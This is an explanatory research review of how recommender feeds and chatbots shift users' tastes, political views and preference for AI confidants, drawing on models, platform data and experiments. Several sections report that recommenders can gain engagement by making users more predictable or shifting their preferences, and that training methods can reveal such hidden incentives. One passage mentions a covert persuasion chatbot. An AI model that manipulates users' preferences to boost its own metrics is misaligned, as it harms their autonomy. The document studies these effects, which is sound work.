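Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's preferences as an arrow p and each item as an arrow q, all of length 1. The coordinates of an arrow stand for features such as cooking and gardening. How much the person likes an item is the inner product p·q, which you get by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. After each showing, the preference becomes:

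new p ∝ p + η(p·q)q

Here η sets how far one showing moves a person, and the new arrow is always shrunk or stretched back to length 1.

Suppose Nora's preferences are (0.8, 0.6), where the coordinates measure cooking and gardening, a cooking video is (1, 0), and η is 0.1. Her liking for the video starts at 0.80. One showing adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to her cooking coordinate, which gives (0.88, 0.6). Rescaling turns that into about (0.83, 0.56), so her liking rises to 0.83. Every further showing multiplies the cooking coordinate by 1.1 before rescaling, and after twenty showings her liking is 0.99. Her gardening coordinate has fallen from 0.6 to 0.11, although she saw nothing about gardening. Because the model fixes the length of her preference vector, a stronger taste for one thing always means a weaker taste for something else.

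People in the model move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, a pattern called biased assimilation, so a small initial difference can grow very large. If one person starts with a liking of 0.1 for a video and another starts with −0.1, they reach about 0.98 and −0.98 after forty showings.

In the model, Nora's preferences don't move back when the showings stop. Retention is 100%, so every step counts in full however long ago it happened. Dean and Morgenstern also analyse a version in which people become less sensitive over time, with steps that shrink in proportion to the number of showings. Nora still ends up at the cooking video. They mention preferences that change without any recommendation as a possible extension.

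### Why high ratings are easy to get

The highest possible liking is 1 per showing. If the recommender keeps playing Nora the same cooking video, her liking falls short of that by 0.20 the first time, 0.17 the second and 0.15 the third. The shortfalls shrink so quickly that they add up to only about 1.3, whether she sees the video a hundred times or a million.

The choice of video hardly matters in the long run. If her liking for a video starts at 0.1, it rises to 0.56 after twenty showings and 0.98 after forty. The recommender also needs little initial information about her. It can show her one of two contrasting items for a while, then keep showing it if she responds well or switch permanently to the other if she doesn't. Dean and Morgenstern prove that this works even when her responses are noisy, as long as she starts out liking one of the items and disliking the other.

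If tastes move like this, high ratings are poor evidence that a recommender has learned much about its users, because they come to like what it shows them. When each person repeatedly gets the nearest item in the catalogue, everyone near that item ends up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. Unlike polarisation, which splits a whole population between two poles, mode collapse can leave people settled on many different items, with only the variety around each one lost.

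### Keeping a preference nearly fixed

A recommender that always shows a user the item closest to their preferences still changes those preferences, because the user drifts towards the item unless it already matches them exactly. To show users things they like without changing them, Dean and Morgenstern propose choosing at random among several items, with probabilities that make the items' effects on the user's preferences cancel on average.

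For example, the catalogue might also contain a video about growing vegetables, at (0.28, 0.96). Nora likes it exactly as much as the cooking video, at 0.80, but it moves her preferences towards gardening. If the recommender picks between the two at random with equal probability, the average addition to her preferences is (0.051, 0.038). That points the same way as her current preferences, (0.8, 0.6), so it only lengthens her arrow, and the rescaling removes the extra length.

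This requires a catalogue rich enough that some mixture of its items reproduces Nora's taste while relying mostly on items that fit her fairly well. With only cooking and baking videos, no mixture could keep her preferences where they are. The proof also requires steps that shrink over time, because with constant steps her preferences never quite settle. And the recommender has to know her initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern show that her reactions to a varied set of items can in principle reveal these, but they leave a method that handles noisy reactions to future work.

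The balanced recommender would also look worse to the company, because Nora's average liking stays at about 0.80, while repeating the cooking video raises it to 0.99. Anyone who compared the two systems by their ratings would choose the one that changed her preferences.

### When a slight tendency to drift grows

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, model the recommender's learning as well. Their system gives each item a score, converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, and shows high-scoring items more often. They assume that the user's real chance of liking an item is slightly higher than the prediction when the prediction is above 50%, and slightly lower when it is below 50%. This gap is largest when the user's opinion is mild and almost disappears when it is firm.

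Suppose sensitivity is fairly low, at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system predicts a 60% chance that Nora will like a video, her actual chance is about 66%. She responds better than predicted, so the system raises its estimate. But when the estimate reaches 66%, her actual chance is about 73%, so the estimate has to rise again.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has only one resting point, a user with no preferences, and that anyone with even a slight preference moves away from it. The result requires items that vary along every feature, but it holds however weak the user's tendency to drift is. A weak tendency is enough because nothing fades in this process. In the earlier feedback equation, growth continued without limit only if feedback at least replaced what faded.

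In simulations with invented items and with real film and music ratings, the preferences of more sensitive users drifted faster. Recommenders that favoured their top-scoring items more strongly narrowed sooner to items that resembled the user's initial taste. Even when only 0.1% of the items were of a "problematic" type, users who leaned towards that type received more and more of it, often after similar but ordinary items had led the system in that direction.

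*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) criticises the model for letting the system's estimate directly change what the user likes. Real people can only react to what they encounter, but in the model, Nora likes a video she has never watched more when the system's estimate for it rises, even though she can't see the estimate.

Kalimeris and colleagues, three of whom worked at Facebook, also ran a test on the company's video recommender. They selected people whose recommendations had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week. For half of them, about 37,000 people, they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth of their usual value for three weeks. These users saw less of the content than the others did, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The researchers didn't measure users' tastes, but if repeated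 exposure had made people much keener on these videos, seeing fewer of them would probably have made them less active. Facebook's summary of the research raises the possibility that a system can amplify interactions that don't reflect what users really want. The result fits that explanation at least as well as a change of taste.

### What a recommender can gain by changing people

In these models, people drift as a side effect. Training may also favour certain recommendations because of how they change people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable.

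If Nora clicks on 60% of the political videos she sees and 50% of the cooking videos, a system trained only on the next click shows her politics and gets 60 clicks from 100 videos. If each cooking video also makes her one percentage point more likely to click on the next cooking video, up to 80%, a system trained on total clicks over all 100 videos would do better by showing her only cooking. It would lose about half a click over the first ten videos but finish with about 75 clicks.

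Carroll and colleagues describe a direct incentive for recommenders to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. This incentive depends on the time horizon used in training. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube moved around 2011–2012 from optimising click rate to optimising watch time and session length. A session is a longer horizon than one click, but it ends when the user closes the app, so optimising session length alone does not reward a recommender for shaping a taste that takes months to form.

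Shortening a recommender's planning horizon removes its incentive to shift users' preferences, but those preferences may still drift. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier paper by Carroll's group, warns that even short-sighted systems can cause systematic and undesirable shifts. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, for example, a recommender that only picks the best next video can still shift Nora's preferences until they fully match that video.

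The usual measures of quality may also miss the problem. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that kept a user's taste moving by showing only items in the direction it was already heading. For users whose tastes could change, this recommender beat a standard one on both engagement and the diversity of what they watched.

### Incentives that a training method can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that training on the next click is not a reliable way for a company to avoid the incentive to shift users' preferences. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a system's performance but the system learns as though it wouldn't. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the goal stays the same.

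In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating makes the next round worth one point more. A program that counts only the current round should therefore defect, and the ordinary learning programs nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had been cooperating scored well because of their earlier choices, so they multiplied. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating, although each one was still learning only from its current reward.

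Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The program usually repeated its previous choice, so rounds in which it cooperated tended to follow other cooperative rounds. It then attributed the benefit of the earlier choice to the current one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers who cared little for the top article used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among systems with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed readers' interests more than ordinarily trained systems of the same accuracy. Below that level they changed them less, so perhaps only fairly good predictors can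 exploit the incentive.

The paper emphasises that the drift was built into its simulation, so the results can't show that real readers change. They do show that the training method can increase a drift that already exists. This may matter outside the laboratory. A company that runs several versions of its recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement is making a similar selection by hand, even if each version only predicts the next click.

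Their proposed remedy, context swapping, repeatedly moves each program between separate copies of its environment so that it can't benefit from its own earlier influence. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests but worked poorly in the news simulation. Carroll and colleagues' experiments on the incentive also used simulated users. Luo and Yao studied a real platform, but their result concerns a recommender that learned what people wanted, not one that gained by changing it.

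### Do people move as the models assume?

In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether the order of recommendations affects how much people enjoy them. Participants read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated each one from 1 to 9. One group of 40 saw the series in rotation, and another of 38 saw all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, so their average ratings should have been about the same if preferences were fixed. But the rotation group rated the liberal political cartoons 0.57 points higher (95% interval 0.30 to 0.84) and the conservative ones 0.45 points higher. It also rated a family series higher, while the other two series showed no clear difference.

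The averages combine two groups that responded differently. People who read comics every day rated all five series higher when they came in blocks, while occasional readers rated all five 0.55 to 1.48 points higher in rotation. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, seeing ten comics in a row from a series someone likes should make them like it more. That roughly fits the daily readers, but the occasional readers seem to have got bored. The groups were small (33 daily and 45 occasional readers), and the session lasted less than half an hour. Each block also came at a fixed stage of the session, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

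Boredom also appears in music streaming. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, found that listeners' interest in a new song rises over the first few plays, peaks and then falls, much as liking does in experiments on mere exposure. *Ex2Vec* (2023) reports the same curve for new albums but a steady decline for classic rock, which many listeners presumably knew already. Dean and Morgenstern's rule includes only the rising part of the curve. Still, Nora can be sick of one track and want more by the same band, so boredom with single items doesn't rule out a drift towards similar items.

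Curmei and colleagues looked to psychology for better foundations. In one advertising experiment they review, each extra exposure to product images of a certain shape raised people's ratings of the shape by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03. Other studies found that enjoyment wears off, with ratings of a song, for example, falling by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

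Curmei and colleagues model exposure and adaptation with simple rules. Exposure moves a person's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever she sees, even if she dislikes it, whereas in Dean and Morgenstern's model a disliked item moves her taste away. Adaptation moves her taste a fixed fraction of the way back to its usual level. If each cooking video closes 10% of the gap between Nora's taste and cooking, and adaptation then closes about 5% of the gap between her new taste and her usual one, her taste settles roughly two-thirds of the way towards cooking. When the videos stop, it returns to where it began. These rules are better grounded than the alternatives, but Curmei and colleagues didn't test them on data from real recommenders, so they are still unproven in this setting.

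People also ignore much of what a recommender offers. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) simulates users who choose among recommendations according to their own preferences, with extreme topics appealing strongly to only a few of them. Most users pass over extreme content, so the system learns to offer it less, and this feedback can reduce the content's reach.

Nora's friends, work and surroundings influence her too. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a conversation about gardening could multiply her gardening coordinate by 1.1, just as a cooking video does to her cooking coordinate. If she has as many of these conversations as she sees cooking videos, the two cancel and her liking for cooking stays at 0.80. If she sees twice as many videos as she has conversations, her liking still reaches 0.99, but after 40 videos instead of 20. Having fewer conversations than videos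 only slows the drift, because the effects of past influences don't fade in this model. Curmei and colleagues' version adds a pull back to her usual taste, so the same conversations would also limit how far she drifts.

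## What usage records and feed experiments show about tastes and views

Usage records and experiments that change people's feeds help show whether a feed's effects on real people last or fade. The records mostly cover tastes and can span years, while the experiments mostly cover political views and last between half an hour and a few months.

### Three measures of narrowing

Much of this research is about whether recommenders narrow people's tastes and views. The writer Eli Pariser popularised this worry in 2011 with the term "filter bubble", in which a recommender learns what people like and shows them more and more of the same.

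The simplest measure of narrowing is the number of different songs a person plays. Entropy also reflects how evenly they spread their plays. To calculate it, you multiply each song's share of the plays by the base-2 logarithm of that share, add up the results and drop the minus sign. Four songs with equal shares give 2 bits, and one song on repeat gives 0.

Neither measure accounts for how similar the songs are. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) represents each song as an arrow, and songs that people often put on the same playlists point in similar directions. It averages the arrows of everything a person played, then calculates how closely her songs align with that average. The score is near 1 when her songs are very similar and lower when they are more varied.

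Suppose Nora plays 20 songs a month for three months. The songs are folk, funk, hip-hop or Gregorian chant. Any two songs from different genres have a similarity of 0, and any two folk songs have a similarity of 0.9.

| Month | What Nora plays | Distinct songs | Entropy | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | One song of each kind, five times each | 4 | 2 bits | 0.50 |
| June | The same songs, but the folk song 17 times | 4 | 0.85 bits | 0.85 |
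| December | Four folk songs, five times each | 4 | 2 bits | 0.96 |

Nora now hears only folk, but the number of songs and their entropy are the same in December as in January. Entropy across genres would show the change. On Spotify it agrees fairly well with the similarity score (a correlation of −0.77, negative because a high score means narrow listening).

All three measures can miss preference drift. If Nora replaced her four folk songs with four metal songs that were just as similar to one another, every number in the December row would stay the same. Studies of narrowing therefore show how broad a person's taste is, but not whether the person has come to like different things.

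### A changed person or a changed menu

As with Nora's cooking videos, a viewing record can't show whether a person's taste changed or the platform changed what it offered, and companies often change what they offer. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), for example, describes a 2021 ranking update that explicitly made political and civic news less visible.

Researchers can separate the effect of what a feed shows from the effect of a user's taste by comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment, when her taste is the same for both. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) made this comparison for Twitter users and found that the algorithmic feed concentrated attention on fewer accounts than the chronological one. Elon Musk, the platform's owner, gained a disproportionate share.

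Large randomised comparisons can also isolate an algorithm's effect on what people are shown. Twitter kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed as a control group, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. On TikTok, automated accounts received recommendations that leaned Republican, according to *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. These findings describe what the platforms showed and don't establish whether anyone's views changed.

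### Films, songs and videos over time

*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), by Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, is an early long-run study of individual users, based on records from the film-rating site MovieLens. The study used tags that users had attached to films to measure how similar the films were, and compared the start and end of people's rating histories. The recommended films became slightly more alike over time. But people who watched what the site recommended narrowed their viewing less than people who didn't, and rated films more positively.

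That comparison can't show that the recommendations caused the difference, because people chose whether to follow them, and more curious viewers may have been more willing to try a suggestion. It was also hard to know which films people had found through recommendations, a challenge listed in *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*, GroupLens' post about the study.

Anderson and colleagues' main dataset covers over 100 million Spotify users, who played songs about 70 billion times in the first 28 days of July 2019. The researchers separated listening that users directed themselves, such as searches and their own playlists, from listening that Spotify programmed, such as personalised playlists and radio. For the vast majority of paying subscribers, programmed listening was narrower.

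This doesn't show that the programme narrowed anyone's taste. Nora might use a personalised playlist when she wants music like what she already plays, and look for music on her own when she wants something different. Anderson and colleagues mention this explanation and call their result an association.

They also followed subscribers for a year. The breadth of someone's listening in July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with its breadth a month later and at 0.56 with its breadth a year later. If breadth doesn't really change in a month, the first correlation is below 1 only because a single month's record is noisy, and correcting for that noise raises the one-year correlation to about 0.78. Breadth therefore seems fairly stable but not fixed. People whose listening became broader had moved towards music they found themselves and away from programmed music, though again either change could have caused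 the other.

Spotify has reasons both to narrow people's tastes and to keep them broad. In a one-week experiment with 540,000 users of the free service, Anderson and colleagues compared playlists ranked by similarity to the user's taste with playlists ranked by popularity. Ranking by similarity led to 26% more plays among people with narrow tastes but only 10% more among people with broad ones. A recommender designed to increase plays therefore gains more from narrow listeners. But broad listeners were much less likely than narrow listeners to leave Spotify within a year, even when both played the same number of songs.

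*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who adopted Spotify then heard a wider set of music. Larger sets overlap more by chance, and after adjusting for this, adopting Spotify made listeners less alike. The effect grew over time and was stronger among heavy users, which is some evidence against the fear that everyone ends up with the same taste. *Follow the guides* (2021) found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could push variety in opposite directions, depending on the listener. It also found that popular French radio stations usually repeated songs more than streaming listeners did, but often played more songs by less popular artists.

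Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to separate the effect of people's own choices from that of YouTube's recommendations. They picked 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these histories, 93 came from people who watched far-right videos heavily. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations from the sidebar or the home page.

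The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the real person. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. On average, YouTube's recommendations in 2023 were more moderate than the videos these people chose. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also cite earlier studies that followed real viewers for many months and found no average rise in their consumption of radical videos.

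The experiment uses the gap between the accounts as its measure of the user's preference. But a real person's choices may already reflect years of recommendations, so this "preference" could include a shift that YouTube caused earlier, perhaps before it changed its algorithm in 2019. Automated accounts also have no tastes that could drift. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about what YouTube recommends, but little evidence about whether those recommendations had changed people.

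A second test measured how quickly the recommender adjusts. When accounts switched from far-right to centrist videos, far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the home page after 90. At Nora's ten videos a day, that would be three or four days for the sidebar and more than nine for the home page. A longer history of far-right viewing slowed the adjustment on the home page but not in the sidebar. But the accounts fit months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently at normal speed.

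### Experiments that changed the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023, and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Users with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes. Studies of reshared posts and of content from like-minded sources on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

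*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on slanted recommendations, with 8,883 people. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, each person watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each time from four suggestions. For some people, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were evenly split. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

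The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos people chose rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and only two comparisons showed a clear shift. Both came from one of the minimum wage experiments, where conservatives moved by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05.

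However, people given a slanted menu watched only slightly more videos from their own side than people given a balanced one. The difference was 6 to 12 percentage points, or a quarter to half of one video across four choices. Where the starting video had an effect, moderates who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one, so the videos could persuade.

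In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that didn't. This is fairly strong evidence that a single session doesn't pull people down a "rabbit hole".

Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of exposure. The fading equation shows how effects too small for these experiments to detect could add up. If each weekly session moved someone by 0.01 and 40% of that remained after four weeks, the total would level off at about 0.05, assuming steady fading. Liu and colleagues doubt that researchers could recruit enough people to detect much smaller effects under controlled conditions.

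Removing or adding one kind of post can have a clearer effect than changing the whole mix. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down people's feeds on X. This changed affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than the other one. People who saw fewer such posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness while using the feed, and people who saw more reported increases of about the same size. The researchers found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment, so daily changes in mood of this kind probably don't accumulate.

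### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested separately whether switching on X's feed algorithm affects users and whether switching it off removes those effects. They randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. X let users choose either feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

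Turning the algorithm on made political opinions more conservative. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, people who switched to the algorithm were 0.12 SD more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the index. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarisation.

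The raw averages for individual questions show the asymmetry:

| Answer | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

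After seven weeks, the newcomers to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had already been using it. If the effect kept growing for years, long-term users' answers should have shifted much further. The results fit an effect that levels off within weeks and then persists. However, this comparison isn't randomised, and people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news.

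The study probably didn't miss a large effect of turning the algorithm off. The estimated change in the index was 0.017 SD, in the conservative direction if anything, and its p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If the algorithm had earlier moved its regular users by 0.12 SD, and 60% of a shift fades each month once the influence stops, they would have moved back by almost 0.1 SD in seven weeks, which is well outside the interval. Either the shift lasts longer than that, something kept renewing it, or the algorithm never moved these users that much.

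Gauthier and colleagues propose that the accounts people follow keep the effect going. They collected the first 100 posts in some participants' chronological and algorithmic feeds. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one. Posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, while posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were then more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. People who switched away from it kept following the same kinds of accounts as people who stayed on it.

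A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so new follows change it as well. Researchers moved some people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. The share of posts by conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5). If Nora tried the algorithm for seven weeks, turning it off would not restore her old feed. She would also have to work out which accounts she would never have followed without the algorithm.

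This is a clear example of how path dependence could work, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than others. The randomised comparison shows that the algorithm changed both opinions and follows, but not that the follows kept the opinions in place, because nobody randomly removed the follows. The share of people who followed at least one conservative account rose by only 3.7 percentage points, from 8.0% to 11.7%, which looks too small to sustain all of the change in opinion. That figure leaves out people who already followed one such account and added more. The feed comparison is also based on only the few hundred people who ran the researchers' browser extension.

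The larger gap is that the results for turning the algorithm on and off come from different people. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known differences, and the asymmetry remained, but people who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to what they see. An experiment could turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half of them. This could show whether the shift lasts and whether the change in followed accounts explains it.

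The effect of X's algorithm seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The algorithm seems to have moved people who were already open to conservative messages, whereas Kalla's covert chatbot argued against people's existing views. That may help explain why the algorithm's effect was over three times as large, though both estimates are uncertain enough that the true gap could be much smaller.

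### Why the results differ

These studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they make different comparisons.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Early and late recommendations to the same users | Slightly narrower |
| Anderson and colleagues | Programmed and self-directed listening by the same people | Programmed listening narrower |
| *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* | Adopting Spotify or not | Broader, and less alike |
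| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Recommendations and people's own later choices | Recommendations less partisan |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted and balanced suggestions | Very little change in attitudes |
| Meta's 2020 election study | Algorithm turned off or left on | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm turned on or left off | More conservative opinions |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm turned off or left on | No detectable change in attitudes |

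The music studies can all be right, because Spotify can give Nora a wider range of music than she had before even though its personalised playlists are narrower than what she finds there herself. Its effect on her preferences depends on what the recommender replaces. It may broaden her taste if she would otherwise listen to a radio station with a short playlist, but may narrow it if she would otherwise browse for herself.

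Whether an experiment turned the algorithm on or off explains much of the difference in results on political views. Meta's study and half of the X study turned it off and found no shift, while the other half of the X study turned it on and found one. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether also fit this pattern, because leaving removes followed accounts along with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment of this kind that reduced polarisation. Another, in 2020, reduced reported support for Trump, though the result fell short of the researchers' own threshold.

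Whether the algorithm was turned on or off can't fully explain the difference between the Facebook and X results. Nobody has shown that turning on Facebook's algorithm would have changed attitudes in 2020. Opposite shifts among Facebook's users could also have cancelled out in the average, whereas X's algorithm promoted conservative content to users of both parties.

The size of the effect also depends on which outcome a study measures. Seven weeks on X's algorithm changed opinions about a war and a set of criminal investigations, but not party loyalty, which people have usually held for much longer. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that X's algorithm reduced the amount of news in people's timelines, but that people's perceptions of what they saw changed less than the content did.

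Comparing 23 minutes on a copy of YouTube with seven weeks on X suggests that longer exposure has a larger effect, but those studies also differ in platform, content and dose, so length explains less of the difference than it seems to. A study's timing can matter as much as its length. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed and found that it reduced engagement on average but increased it in about a third of months, so a one-month experiment could find the opposite of the average effect.

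None of these experiments lasted a year. Three-quarters of the participants in the X study were already using the algorithm when the study began, and longer experiments will face the same problem. As fewer people remain who have never used such a feed, researchers will mostly have to study what happens when participants switch it off. That test is the most likely to miss a lasting shift that has already happened.

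## How regular conversation with chatbots changes what people want

Unlike social media feeds, chatbots are new enough that many people have yet to confide in one, so researchers can still ask people what they want before and after the habit forms. So far they have mostly asked whether people come to prefer a chatbot to another person when they want to talk something over. There is less evidence on whether these conversations change what people want in the rest of their lives.

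### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which US adults described an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person, regardless of preference, to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive, and everyone knew which kind of partner they had.

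Afterwards, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger for their next emotional experience. Among those who had talked with the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. The gap appeared both among people who had originally asked for an AI and among those who had asked for a human.

Among the 529 people who talked with the AI, the share choosing an AI rose by only about 2 percentage points, from 67.7% before the conversation. Among the 415 who talked with a stranger, it fell by about 17 points, from 62.2%. Most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who found a stranger less judgemental than they had feared, rather than from the AI winning people over. Their ratings of how non-judgemental a human listener is rose by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. Every group had a conversation, though, so it's possible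 that everyone's preference for AI would otherwise have dropped by the second question and that talking with the AI prevented this.

Only people who had asked for an AI rated the AI conversation above the human one. Yet even among those who had asked for a human, talking to the AI made them more likely to choose an AI next time than talking to a person did. People's stated preferences can apparently shift towards an option they didn't find better.

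### A month of daily chats

Participants in those experiments answered immediately after a single conversation. Shi and colleagues also report a longer trial, run with OpenAI, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could choose both a chatbot and a human.

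Across the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had talked about:

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
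| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Every group used a chatbot, so other events that month could partly explain the overall rise. Comparing the topics gives better evidence that the conversations changed preferences. Preference for AI rose about 13 points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group, and about 11 points more in the open-ended group. Only the personal group had a clearly larger fall in preference for a human than the non-personal group.

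The largest weakness is that the analysis leaves out more than 60% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because they skipped daily chats, missed surveys or used ChatGPT too little. People who disliked confiding in ChatGPT had more reason to quit the personal group than the others, which would make that group look keener on AI than if everyone had stayed. The answers from day 1 suggest a problem of this kind. Random assignment should make groups similar at the start, but 31.6% of the personal group already chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equally large, chance would produce a gap that big only once or twice in a thousand trials. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers, but this can't correct for people who left because the chats were putting them off.

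With only two surveys, it's also unclear whether preferences changed gradually or jumped early. If the personal group's 11.6-point change built up steadily over the four weeks, only about 3 points were in place after the first week, whereas if one or two good conversations were enough, nearly all of the change had happened by then. The five-minute experiments show that a single conversation can change people's beliefs about AI, so an early jump is quite plausible.

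Shi and colleagues call these choices path-dependent, meaning that past experience affects later choices. This does not imply that the preference would last after the chats ended. The final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so nobody knows how much of the shift remained a month later.

The trial doesn't straightforwardly confirm the shorter experiments either, because the questions differ. In the experiments, people chose between an AI and a stranger, and well over half initially preferred the AI. In the trial, "human" could mean a close friend, and only a quarter initially chose AI. In both cases, the researchers asked whom people would like to talk to but didn't record whom they turned to when something went wrong.

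The more often ChatGPT validated someone's feelings in the chat logs, the more likely that person was to choose AI at the end. The odds roughly doubled for each standard deviation increase in validation. Validation may have influenced the choice, but people who were already starting to like the chatbot probably also mentioned more feelings for it to validate.

### Loneliness and dependence in the same trial

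Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that the same 981 people also became, on average, very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

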